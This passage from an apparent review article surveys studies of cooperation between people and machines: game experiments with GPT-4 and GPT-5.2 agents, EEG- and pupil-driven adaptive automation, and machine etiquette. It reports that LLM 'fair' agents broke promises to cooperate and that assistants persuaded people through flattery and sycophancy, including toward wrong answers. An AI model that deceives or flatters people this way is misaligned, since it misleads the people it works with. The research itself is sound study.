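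In the final study, 66 people played three games against each other and against S#. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# did better than two people, which Crandall and colleagues attribute to many people abandoning cooperation after it was established and a good number breaking promises. They estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as the S# pairs if everyone had been loyal and honest.

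The computer hid who the partner was, so the study shows that a program can act well enough to earn human levels of cooperation, but it did not measure the penalty for being known as a machine. Talk also seems essential. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of the same program, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't communicate with them.

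### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some participants played other people, and the rest played agents built on the language model GPT-4. The two players exchanged messages in their own words before choosing whether to cooperate. In the main setting, the researchers told participants which kind of partner they had.

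The agents differed only in a written description of their character. The cooperative agent sought the best joint outcome, and the selfish agent sought the best outcome for itself. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for its own. None of the instructions specified which move to make.

Participants cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. The difference was small and not statistically significant (Cohen's d = −0.11, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals). Participants cooperated clearly less with cooperative agents (a gap of 0.52) and least with selfish ones (0.97). The results were similar when the researchers told participants only that their partners might be machines or humans.

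The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time and kept their promises. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Human readers of the agents' written reasoning attributed most of these defections to wariness of being exploited or of ending up with less. Participants still rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners. They kept their promises to fair agents more often than to the other two kinds of agent, but less often than to people.

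Wang and colleagues plotted participants' cooperation against how often their agents broke promises. Cooperation was highest when agents broke a few, lower when they broke none, and lowest when they broke many. These findings, which Wang and colleagues describe as correlational, don't justify adding broken promises to a machine. The curve may mostly reflect differences between the three characters, which cluster at different points along it. Better messages probably don't explain the result, since participants rated the cooperative agent's messages above the fair agent's. But the fair agent could have differed in other ways, such as in which partners it chose to trust. An experimenter could test the effect of broken promises alone by making the cooperative agent defect at random in one round out of ten.

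### How unconditional help can lower cooperation

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a partner who always cooperates changes how much the other player can earn by defecting. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used a game in which each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The table shows a participant's expected points against two kinds of partner.

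| Participant's plan | Partner who always cooperates | Partner who copies the last move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 150 | 150 |
| Always defect | 185 | 105 |

A defector gains 7 points in the first round against the copying partner and loses 13 in every later one, but gains 7 points every round against the unconditional cooperator. Some people will notice that exploiting the unconditional cooperator is profitable.

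In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 234 people played this game against the language model GPT-5.2 or another person. Without communication, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. When participants chatted before every round with a human partner instead, cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower than with the AI. Once people could talk, the researchers found no machine penalty, meaning no tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person.

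The AI opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. But its play most resembled the copying partner's, and once a participant defected it punished for longer than people did, so this result doesn't clearly favor a kind machine. Many participants cooperated with the AI so steadily that they appeared to be doing so unconditionally. Because it gave them so little cause to retaliate, the data can't show whether they would have kept cooperating after a betrayal.

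The arithmetic in the table can't explain Wang and colleagues' result, however. Their participants met a new partner every round, so no partner could reward or punish them later, and defecting earned more points against all three agents. Wang and colleagues think the result comes from what they call strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate without personal gain, but only with those who would themselves withdraw cooperation from a cheat. This norm doesn't cover a partner that never withdraws cooperation. When asked how other participants behaved, people who had played cooperative agents were split between thinking that others would return the kindness and thinking that others would exploit it. People who had played fair agents expected the most cooperation from others, and this expectation was the best predictor of whether they cooperated themselves.

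Groups that mix people and software agents can show the same pattern. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Replacing three people with software agents that had a record of success didn't make the groups succeed more often, but it raised the human members' average earnings. The most likely reason is that the people contributed less and left more of the cost to the software.

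These results don't contradict Chiou's finding that people shared more with the more generous agent. That agent's help was conditional, since it kept more resources for itself as its own queue grew. People in Wang and colleagues' study also cooperated more with generous agents than with selfish ones. Unconditional help did worse than fair treatment, but not worse than no help.

### Playing against a stranger and operating equipment

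Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a pilot gains nothing by betraying an autopilot. An autopilot that withheld promised support one time in ten to discourage betrayal would therefore only be less reliable.

Even in the games, it is often unclear who benefits from the machine's points. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's winnings and what participants learned about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated much more when they knew that a human would receive the machine's winnings than when they knew that nobody would. Some of the penalty in earlier studies may therefore reflect participants' reasonable judgement that taking points from a program hurts no one.

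Chiou's hospital task lies between the two situations. Participants shared a goal with the agent, as a pilot does with an autopilot, but they also had their own queue to protect, and a nurse they lent might not come back in time. For this kind of work, the games suggest that people may take generous help without returning it. They are less relevant to equipment that has no queue of its own, where an operator who gets too much help has no one to exploit and is more likely to stop paying attention.

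A self-driving car at a junction is a better match for the games. It has a destination, the other driver is a stranger who will probably never meet it again, and a car that always yields encourages people to push in. Unlike the machine in many laboratory games, it also carries someone who is delayed when it yields.

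## Giving support when the operator needs it, or withdrawing it then

Automation can help at the wrong moment even if it has no interests. In a NASA report, Wiener (1989) found that pilots were enthusiastic about flying computerised airliners but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload. Part of the trouble is timing, and Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it needs the crew's attention while they are busy. A typical example is the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route. It does most of its work during cruise, when the crew have little else to do. If a controller assigns a different runway during the descent, one of the pilots may have to type in a new route while also handling the radio and preparing to land.

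Automation can lower a crew's average workload while making the busiest part of a flight harder. In an invented example, a crew flying by hand has a workload score of 30 during a 90-minute cruise and 70 during a 20-minute descent. Automation changes these scores to 20 and 85, so the average over the whole flight falls from 37 to 32. Clumsy automation is therefore a form of mistimed support, even though its designers meant it to help throughout.

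### A loop that follows the operator's state

One remedy is adaptive aiding, automation that changes how much it does as the operator's state or the demands of the task change. The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that help should increase when performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and that the aid should become simpler to use as the work gets harder. He thought the aid would probably have to adjust itself, since the person who needs help is too busy to arrange it.

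Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, describe a NASA system that does this for the drifting-cursor task. It works like a thermostat, in three steps:

1. Measure the operator's state. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a program calculates an index of engagement from it.
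2. Compare the index with a threshold. The threshold is the operator's own average while sitting quietly before the session.
3. Switch the aid. If the index is above the threshold, the autopilot steers. If it is below, the operator gets the stick back.

The index is

$$\frac{20\,\beta}{\alpha+\theta}$$

where $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are the strength of the signal at 13–22, 8–13 and 4–8 cycles per second. Fast activity tends to increase with engagement and slow activity tends to decrease. The program averages the index over the last 20 seconds and repeats the comparison every 2 seconds. Returning the stick to a drowsy pilot is part of the help, because people with too little to do stop paying attention.

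An experimenter can make the automation uncooperative just by reversing step 3. The autopilot then steers while the pilot is disengaged and hands back control when the pilot is already highly engaged. Steering keeps the pilot engaged, so the pilot keeps control. Engineers call the helpful loop negative feedback, because it counteracts a change, and the reversed loop positive feedback, because it amplifies one.

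Alan Pope and two colleagues first used the reversed loop in 1995, to test which of several formulas best measured engagement. They reasoned that if a formula tracked engagement, the helpful loop would switch quickly and regularly, while the reversed loop would produce longer, more variable swings. The formula above gave the clearest contrast.

### What a yoked control rules out

The helpful loop switches often, and frequent switching might be useful by itself. In an earlier experiment, six pilots steered more accurately when autopilot and manual control alternated every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60 seconds, even though the switching did not depend on the pilots' state. To test whether monitoring the operator's brain activity adds any benefit, Prinzel and colleagues randomly divided 36 students into three groups of 12.

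In the adaptive group, each participant's own EEG controlled the autopilot. Each participant in the yoked group received the sequence of switches recorded from someone in the adaptive group. The control group received random sequences with the same number of switches. Everyone did two 16-minute sessions, one with the helpful loop (or a schedule taken from it) and one with the reversed loop. While steering, they counted occasional high tones among low ones.

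The table shows the counting scores and the strength of the brain's response to the high tones about a third of a second after they sounded. This response, called the P300, usually shrinks when another task takes up a person's attention.

| Group | Counting score, helpful | Counting score, reversed | P300, helpful | P300, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 94.3 | 83.3 | 4.40 | 1.75 |
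| Yoked | 87.3 | 85.3 | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Control | 85.0 | 84.3 | 2.18 | 2.10 |

The adaptive group did best with the helpful loop on both measures. Its steering errors were also smallest in that session, and its NASA-TLX workload score was 72.5, compared with 87.7 with the reversed loop. The yoked and control groups averaged about 88. (The report also gives the adaptive group an overall average of 63.7, which can't be right if these two session scores are correct.)

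The yoked participants had the same switches at the same times, so the difference can't come from the number of switches, the total time the autopilot steered or the length of each stretch. That leaves the match between the schedule and the person's own state. This is better evidence about timing than a comparison with an ordinary autopilot would be, although it comes from only 12 people per group doing a simple task.

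However, the yoked control gives people help at times unrelated to their needs, so it is not a neutral condition. The experiment shows that well-timed help beats badly timed help, but not that adaptive aiding beats steering by hand throughout or leaving the autopilot on.

The reversed loop was hardly worse than the random schedule. Perhaps withdrawing help at the worst moment does no more harm than withdrawing it at a random one. The workload scale may also have had little room left to show extra harm, since the ratings were already close to 88 out of 100.

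With the helpful loop, the EEG engagement index averaged about 12 while the autopilot steered and 8 while the participant did. This difference does not show that the autopilot made people more engaged, because the program turned the autopilot on only when the index was high. With the reversed loop, which turned it on when the index was low, the index was higher while the participant steered.

### Brainput and its maladaptive robots

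Solovey, Schermerhorn and colleagues (2012), in *Brainput*, applied the same idea to a person supervising two simulated robots. They measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which passes through the forehead and shows changes in blood oxygen. A program learned to recognise the pattern that appeared when the person was handling two tasks at once.

In the adaptive version, a robot started working on its own when the program detected juggling, and needed instructions again afterwards. In the maladaptive version, it worked on its own when the person was not juggling and needed instructions when they were. In a third version, the brain signal had no effect on the robots. Solovey and colleagues reported that Brainput improved several performance measures and NASA-TLX scores.

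The maladaptive robot had the same abilities and the same information about the person as the adaptive one, so it is a clear example of an uncooperative condition. As with the assistive and disruptive autopilots, some of the gap between the two may come from harm done by the maladaptive robot. The comparison with the robots that ignored the signal is therefore more useful to a designer deciding whether to install brain sensors.

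### Robots that watch their teammates' pupils

A recent study at Tufts University put two people and two robots on a simulated space station. Matthias Scheutz, who also worked on Brainput, was one of the researchers. In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues estimated the participants' workload from their pupils, which widen slightly with mental effort. Light affects pupil size much more, so the researchers first showed each person screens ranging from black to white in a virtual reality headset, and later subtracted the expected response to light.

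The participants marked rock formations on a map while the station's power tubes kept failing. For each repair, a person had to turn the tube off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to turn it back on. The non-adaptive robots patrolled and announced only which wing had a broken tube. The adaptive robots did the same until either person's workload crossed a threshold. For the next 30 seconds, they gave the exact location of any damaged tube they found and waited beside it, reminding the participants that it needed attention.

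| Average per 10-minute session | Non-adaptive robots | Adaptive robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Station health at the end | 37.1 | 47.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People also marked more rocks correctly with the adaptive robots (20.2 versus 16.6), but this difference was not significant.

These are large gains, but the study is weak evidence that reading people's workload caused them. The adaptive robots were in their helpful mode 80% of the time, and in that mode they gave information that the other robots never gave unprompted. A robot that always gave the tube's location might have done as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that a robot always in the helpful mode would have done worse because it would have missed other damaged tubes, but they didn't test one. A yoked control would have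 shown whether the timing mattered.

The sample was also selective. Of 24 pairs, the researchers lost eight to technical problems and excluded three because workload never crossed the threshold. The adaptive robots had a chance to behave differently with all 13 remaining pairs, so the results don't show how much an ordinary pair would gain.

Aygun and colleagues also describe a maladaptive robot that they chose not to build. It would stop moving whenever it detected high workload, leaving the humans to look for broken tubes themselves. Their workload would then stay high and the robot would stay stopped, as in the reversed loop.

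### Choosing the signal

An aid can respond to signals of the operator's state, such as brain activity or pupil size. It can also respond to events, such as an incoming radio call, or to performance, such as the cursor straying too far. Performance is often the easiest to record, but people can hide an overload for a while by trying harder, so the aid may respond only after they have begun to fail.

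Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000 and found the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered the automated support, smaller ones when events triggered it, and the smallest and least consistent when the operator's performance did. In some studies, people felt a heavier workload and more fatigue and anxiety when an aid took over after poor performance than when it responded to events or left the choice to them. A pilot may well resent an aid taking control because of an error they were about to correct.

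Johnson expressed the benefits as Hedges' g, which is read in the same way as Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Average benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | not given |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

This is reasonable evidence that adaptive automation usually reduces workload, but the exact figures are less certain. All three intervals are 0.50 wide, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured in different sets of studies, so they are probably rough. The comparison conditions included both fixed automation and manual control, and some of the "adaptive" systems let the operator do the switching. The averages therefore combine the benefit of well-timed help with the benefit of having any help at all. Only two studies tested how well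 people performed the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

A state signal also has to suit the individual. One person's brain activity may change a lot under load while their heart rate barely changes, and another person may show the opposite. In *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018) recorded each participant during an easy single task and a harder double task, kept only the measures that had changed for that person, and combined them into one workload index.

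The participants watched a map for changes to its icons, and in some sessions also looked for threats in a video. If a participant's index reached the threshold in the first ten minutes, the program began to beep at each change on the map. Otherwise, it switched the beeps on for the last five minutes. Performance improved more among participants who had triggered the beeps than among those who had not.

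Teo and colleagues credit the match between the aid and the person's workload. But the participants' own reactions determined their group. Those who triggered the aid were more strained and probably had more to gain from any help, and they also got it earlier. Pairing each of them with a yoked partner whose beeps started at the same minute would have separated these explanations.

### Choosing the threshold

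Pope's original system automated the task whenever the operator's engagement index was rising, even if the operator was still drowsy. Prinzel and colleagues instead compared the index with the operator's resting average, so a small rise from a very low level no longer turned on the autopilot.

The Tufts team set a stricter threshold. Each participant did a practice task that gradually became overwhelming, and the researchers set the threshold two standard deviations above the average signal. Readings that high should be rare, but the robots spent 80% of their time in the helpful mode, largely because of how the program applied the threshold. It used the highest reading in each 30-second window, so one brief peak from either person was enough to trigger help. If the two people's peaks were independent, each person would need one in only about 55% of windows to reach 80%, since $1 - 0.45^2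 \approx 0.80$. Designers therefore have to test the threshold and the rule for applying it together, because a strict threshold can still produce an aid that is on most of the time.

### Stopping rapid switching

A loop that works well tends to remove the conditions that triggered it. The autopilot takes over, the pilot relaxes, the index falls, and the autopilot returns control, which makes the pilot busy again. In the NASA experiment, the helpful loop averaged 69 switches in 16 minutes, or one every 14 seconds. That rate may be tolerable with a cursor in a laboratory, but few pilots would accept it in an aircraft. In a study of nine people, participants steered better when they alternated with the autopilot every 15 seconds than with longer cycles, but they rated the work as more demanding.

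Designers can slow the switching by averaging the signal over a longer period, requiring it to stay past the threshold for some time, or setting a higher threshold for switching the aid on than for switching it off. They can also set a minimum time for each mode, such as the Tufts team's 30 seconds. Teo and colleagues chose the simplest method and never withdrew the aid once it had started. This prevents flicker, but after one difficult minute the operator has the aid for the rest of the session, whether or not they still need it.

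Most of these methods also make the aid slower to respond, and a slow aid can miss the busy period altogether. Suppose a pilot's measured load is 40 when the radio is quiet and 80 during calls, which come in 24-second bursts separated by 16 seconds of quiet. Every 2 seconds, the program averages the load over the last 20 seconds. To prevent flicker, it switches the autopilot on only after this average has stayed above a threshold of 70 for 10 seconds, and off only after it has stayed below the threshold for 10 seconds. For simplicity, assume that the autopilot doesn't affect the measured load.

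| Time (seconds) | Event | Average load | Autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Calls begin | 40 | Off |
| 16 | Average passes the threshold | 72 | Off, 10-second wait begins |
| 24 | Calls end | 80 | Off |
| 26 | Wait ends | 76 | Switches on |
| 30 | Average drops below the threshold | 68 | On, 10-second wait begins |
| 40 | Next calls begin | 48 | Switches off |

The autopilot steers for 14 seconds of the quiet gap, stops just as the next calls arrive, and does not steer during the busy period. This repeats for as long as the bursts continue. The designers meant to build a cooperative machine, but the pilot gets the same support pattern as from a reversed loop.

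An assessor could tell the two apart by lengthening the bursts. In a 60-second burst, the slow autopilot would switch on after 26 seconds and help for the remaining 34, while a reversed loop would stay off for most of the burst.

Without the 10-second wait, the autopilot would engage after 16 seconds, in time for the last third of a 24-second burst. If the program also averaged over only 4 seconds, help would come after 4 seconds, but a few seconds of noise in the signal could then trigger it. An aid that responded to the radio call wouldn't need to wait for the pilot's load to rise. It would help even when the pilot was coping easily, but that is a minor drawback for a predictable burst of work.

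### Who makes the switch

Chiou found that busy participants neglected the button for requesting staff, which fits Rouse's reason for letting the aid start itself. But an aid that takes over without asking can leave the operator unsure who is doing what. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each flew four ten-minute sessions on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery that could automate any of the four tasks.

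In the forced sessions, the system switched the automation on and off without the pilots' input. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to follow the suggestion. The researchers also varied whether pilots could see a panel showing their estimated workload and the thresholds for switching.

The system took a workload score for each combination of tasks from a computer model rather than measuring the pilots. Because the events were scripted, it could also look 5 seconds ahead. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a machine can detect overload, but it avoids the detection delay and so isolates the handover.

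The researchers froze the screen during each session and asked questions to test the pilots' situation awareness, including its two higher levels, comprehension and projection. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Average | Rationale hidden, forced | Rationale hidden, voluntary | Rationale visible, forced | Rationale visible, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
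| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| NASA-TLX | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Asking pilots first clearly helped their comprehension and their radio task, whether or not they could see the rationale. But one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated, and pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would naturally remember that better. Pilots also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated if they had made the choice themselves. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-placed trust, but it might also be complacency, since the automation scored only about 80% on that task.

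Their conclusion about the panel showing the automation's rationale is much harder to accept. They report that the panel increased workload, hurt multitasking and weakened projection, and they recommend hiding it by default during demanding flying. But their own averages show better multitasking and much better projection with the panel, and pilots rated their workload practically the same in all four conditions. The analysis combined many measures into a few composite scores, and the direction of some measures may have been lost in the process. Until someone repeats the experiment, it supports asking pilots before switching but gives no good reason to hide the explanation from them.

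Asking operators before helping them can delay the help in an emergency, and this study could easily have missed that effect. The pilots were rested, trained and expecting the suggestions, but a switch that changes colour is easy to overlook when a real emergency takes up all of someone's attention. Designers could measure how long suggestions go unanswered at different levels of workload. If the delay grows sharply as the work gets harder, help that waits for the operator's consent will tend to arrive late for the people who need it most.

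## Machines that are rude, or that compete with the operator

Asking before taking over is partly a matter of timing and partly one of manners. Researchers use the term automation etiquette for how a machine behaves towards its operator, such as whether it interrupts, how it words a correction and how abruptly a robot moves. An experimenter can make a machine less cooperative by having it behave rudely while keeping its help the same, but this is difficult because a change of manner often changes the help too. Another method is to give the operator and the machine competing goals, or to tell the operator that their goals compete.

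### Advice that waits and advice that interrupts

In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested the etiquette of an automated aid with 16 people, some of them pilots. The participants did the tracking and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery by hand while the aid monitored the engine readings and displayed instructions on when to look for a fault and which readings to check.

The patient version of the aid gave a five-second warning before its advice. It gave no advice if the participant was already making the check, and waited for them to finish one check before suggesting the next. The impatient version gave no warning, advised people to do what they were already doing, and suggested the next check too early. Parasuraman and Miller tested each version at two levels of reliability, with correct advice for either 6 or 8 malfunctions out of 10.

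Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable aid (p < 0.01) and with the patient one (p < 0.05), and they also trusted these aids more. With a patient aid that was right 6 times in 10, they did almost as well as with an impatient aid that was right 8 times in 10, so in this comparison good manners made up for poor reliability. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 participants that is weak evidence that the two aids were equally good. People did best, and trusted the aid most, when it was both patient and reliable, so bad advice still hurt performance even when the aid was patient.

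Interrupting someone in the middle of a diagnosis may slow them down whether or not they find it rude. To test this, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people general reminders not to neglect the engine, which either interrupted them or didn't. The interruptions had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust, so the researchers concluded that the original advice had done harm because it was rude. But four people are too few to show that interruptions have no effect. A vague reminder is also easier to ignore than an instruction to move on, which the participant has to read and compare with what they are doing. The impatient aid was both rude and badly timed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

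### Rude feedback that leaves the advice alone

A follow-up, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021), came closer to changing only the aid's manner. It analyzed data from 204 students, who worked online with an aid that was again either 60% or 80% reliable. They had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. In a version meant to feel more serious, they matched friendly and enemy military units instead. The aid listed possible pairs, either unsorted or with the best first.

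The polite and rude aids differed only in the feedback they gave after each choice, so the feedback couldn't interrupt the work. The polite aid praised correct answers, apologised for bad news and encouraged the student. The rude one gave only the words "correct answer" after a success. After a mistake, it told the student in red that they were wrong and had, for example, cost the company a fare.

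Students with the rude aid chose correctly in 68.9% of taxi trials, compared with 64.3% for those with the polite aid, the opposite of what Guyton expected. In the military version, the aid's manner made no difference to accuracy. The rude aid raised reported workload, but only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Across the whole experiment, manner accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis appears to have treated each student's four blocks of trials as independent observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

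Total trust scores were nearly the same with both aids, but answers to two individual questions differed. Students with the rude aid felt less confident that they could do the task without it (62.8 versus 66.7 on a scale from 10 to 100). When the aid ranked the pairs, they also reported relying on it more (59.8 versus 53). According to an abstract of the published study, catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), rudeness increased automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice without checking it enough. This improved performance with the most capable version of the aid, which ranked the pairs and was 80% reliable.

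Relying more on an aid helps only if the aid's judgement is better than the operator's. If scolding makes operators doubt themselves, it could also lead them to make more mistakes by following a bad aid. A designer who saw only the improved scores might conclude that rudeness works and miss this risk.

### A gentle robot and a rude one

A machine can also be rude through its movement and tone of voice. Aoki, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots on humans*, placed the humanoid robot iCub near people doing the tracking, monitoring and radio tasks for five minutes. The robot told participants which key to press when a light or dial needed attention, pointed out wrong key presses and warned them when the cursor strayed. It did not help with the radio.

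Fifteen people worked with a gentle robot, 14 with a rude one, and another 14 did the tasks without a robot. Both robots used the same words. The gentle robot spoke slowly and took 3 seconds over each gesture, while the rude one spoke fast, with hard consonants, and took 1.25 seconds. The table gives the median for each group.

| Measure | No robot | Gentle robot | Rude robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
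| Time to retune the radio (seconds) | 6.86 | 6.88 | 7.95 |
| Cursor's distance from the centre | 0.088 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Time to respond to a light or dial (seconds) | 1.87 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Skin conductance response, a sign of arousal | 0.225 | 0.79 | 1.31 |

People with the gentle robot retuned the radio faster than those with the rude one (p = 0.04) and kept the cursor closer to the centre (p < 0.0001), but they did not respond faster to the lights and dials. The effects were fairly small. A randomly chosen radio response from the gentle group would be faster than one from the rude group about 60% of the time, and the gentle group would do better at tracking about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

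These results are also less certain than the p-values suggest. The tracking comparison used 435 measurements from only 29 people, and someone who tracks badly in one 20-second stretch will probably track badly in the next. A few clumsy participants in the rude group could have produced much of the difference.

Aoki and colleagues conclude that a well-designed robot can significantly enhance multitasking, but their results support this only in comparison with a rude robot. People working alone did as well as those with the gentle robot on the radio task and better on the other two, although the researchers did not test these differences for significance. Participants responded more slowly to the lights and dials with either robot than alone, even though the robot told them which key to press. The gentle robot seems to have distracted people less than the rude one, rather than helped them.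 Only two participants looked at the robot while working, so any effect probably came from its voice and from movement at the edge of their vision.

### A robot that has the last word

In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, a study for the US Army, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) compared a directive communication style, which is dominant and precise, with a nondirective one, which is friendly and attentive. The 32 participants watched the street for threats while a simulated robot searched a building. When someone entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly judged who the person was and what they were doing.

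In the directive condition, the exchange ended once the participant had confirmed or corrected the robot's judgement. In the nondirective condition, the robot then said whether it agreed with the participant's answer. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of this extra message, which could contradict the participant, rather than the effect of friendliness.

Participants in the nondirective condition correctly identified 58.8% of the people in the street, compared with 73.0% in the directive condition (p = 0.12). When traffic was heavy, the nondirective group took 6 seconds to identify armed people, compared with 4 seconds for the directive group (p = 0.02). When traffic was light, the two groups were about equally fast. Wright and colleagues found no difference in trust, situation awareness or opinions of the robot.

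Overall NASA-TLX workload scores were about the same across conditions, but people in the directive condition reported more physical demand. Those in the nondirective condition blinked for longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental workload. They suggest that feedback from the robot made people feel more competent, so they didn't notice how hard they were working. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how competent people felt.

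Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical power of their tests on the street-watching task was below 0.3, so the tests would miss most real differences. They therefore counted any medium-sized difference as meaningful, even if it was not statistically significant. This makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect, especially with so many comparisons.

They conclude that a robot can have the final say "with little concern", while noting that the extra exchange takes time. That conclusion is hard to accept for urgent work. People and vehicles typically crossed the monitored area in about ten seconds, so taking two extra seconds to recognise an armed person is a large delay. A designer could let the robot reply only when it disagrees, or hold its reply until the street is quiet.

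### Whether good manners earn undeserved trust

A machine's politeness usually isn't evidence of how often it is right, so any trust that politeness alone adds may turn into overtrust.

In Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, people trusted the patient aid more even though it was no more reliable. This gives some reason to worry, but they also diagnosed more faults with it, so it may have deserved some of the extra trust. Guyton's much larger study found no difference in overall trust. Wright and colleagues found none either, but their study was small enough to miss one. These experiments suggest that manner can affect workload and performance a little, but that its effect on trust is less consistent.

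Results for AI assistants are also mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people to decide on a risk budget for a fictional flood barrier. They first read a recommendation from experts, then chatted with an assistant that argued against it. The warm version of the assistant used the same arguments as the neutral one, but added greetings, praise and emojis.

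Warmth alone reduced how far the assistant shifted participants' confidence in the experts, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. With every version of the assistant, most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds after the chat. Some may have found the praise insincere, but they still followed the arguments. The experiment shows how easily people defer to an assistant, but it can't show whether they were wrong to do so, because the scenario had no correct answer.

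In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. One version always argued for the correct answer, and another for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

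Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. This doesn't prove that flattery worked, because an assistant might praise people more once they start to agree with it. The effect of feedback is much better established, since the experimenters controlled who received it. That effect also suggests that charm is more dangerous in some jobs than in others. A pilot can see at once when a polite autopilot lets the cursor drift, but someone who takes advice on a diagnosis may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

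The way a machine is built can also link its manner to its reliability. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training language models to sound warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Experimenters comparing a warm model with a neutral one therefore have to check that both give equally good answers.

### Playing with or against a computer

To study rival goals, Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) built an online game in which two players move paddles to bounce falling balls back up (*Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*). They tested 63 pairs of people and 288 people who each played with a computer program. They set four workload levels by changing the number of balls, and designed the program to miss about as often as people did, around 5% of balls at the lowest level and 65% at the highest.

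Everyone played under three sets of instructions:

- When collaborating, the players worked towards a single team score.
- When competing, each tried to outscore the other.
- When playing separately, each player could hit only balls of their own colour, and the others passed through their paddle.

Pairs of people missed fewer balls when they collaborated than when they competed, but for people paired with the program, collaborating or competing made little difference. To compare the pairs at the same level of difficulty, Bennett and colleagues also estimated how many balls each pair could handle while missing 40% of them.

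| Benefit of collaborating rather than competing | Two people | Person and program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in balls missed (percentage points) | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Extra balls handled at a 40% miss rate | 1.22 | 0.14 |

Neither of the program's differences was statistically significant. Human pairs also had a miss rate about 5 percentage points lower overall than human-machine pairs, although the two were about equal at the lowest workload.

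Competing pairs still missed fewer balls than people playing separately. A ball that either paddle could hit had two chances of being saved, so the difference doesn't show that rivalry made them try harder. A program that competes with a person can therefore improve their joint result by catching what the person misses.

#### Measuring what a pair loses by working together

Two players usually catch more balls than one, so a raw score can hide how much they get in each other's way. Bennett and colleagues used a measure called workload capacity, which compares a pair's results with what the players' separate results predict:

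$$C = p_A p_B - p_{AB}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of balls that each player misses when playing separately, and $p_{AB}$ is the share the pair misses together. Suppose one player misses 40% and the other 50%. If neither affects the other, a ball should get past both 20% of the time. If the pair misses 26%, then $C = 0.20 - 0.26 = -0.06$, so they miss 6 more balls per hundred than predicted. A positive score means the pair did better than predicted.

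Every type of pair scored below zero under both the collaborative and the competitive instructions. Human pairs lost less than human-machine pairs, and players lost less when they collaborated than when they competed. However, collaborating with the program reduced the loss only slightly.

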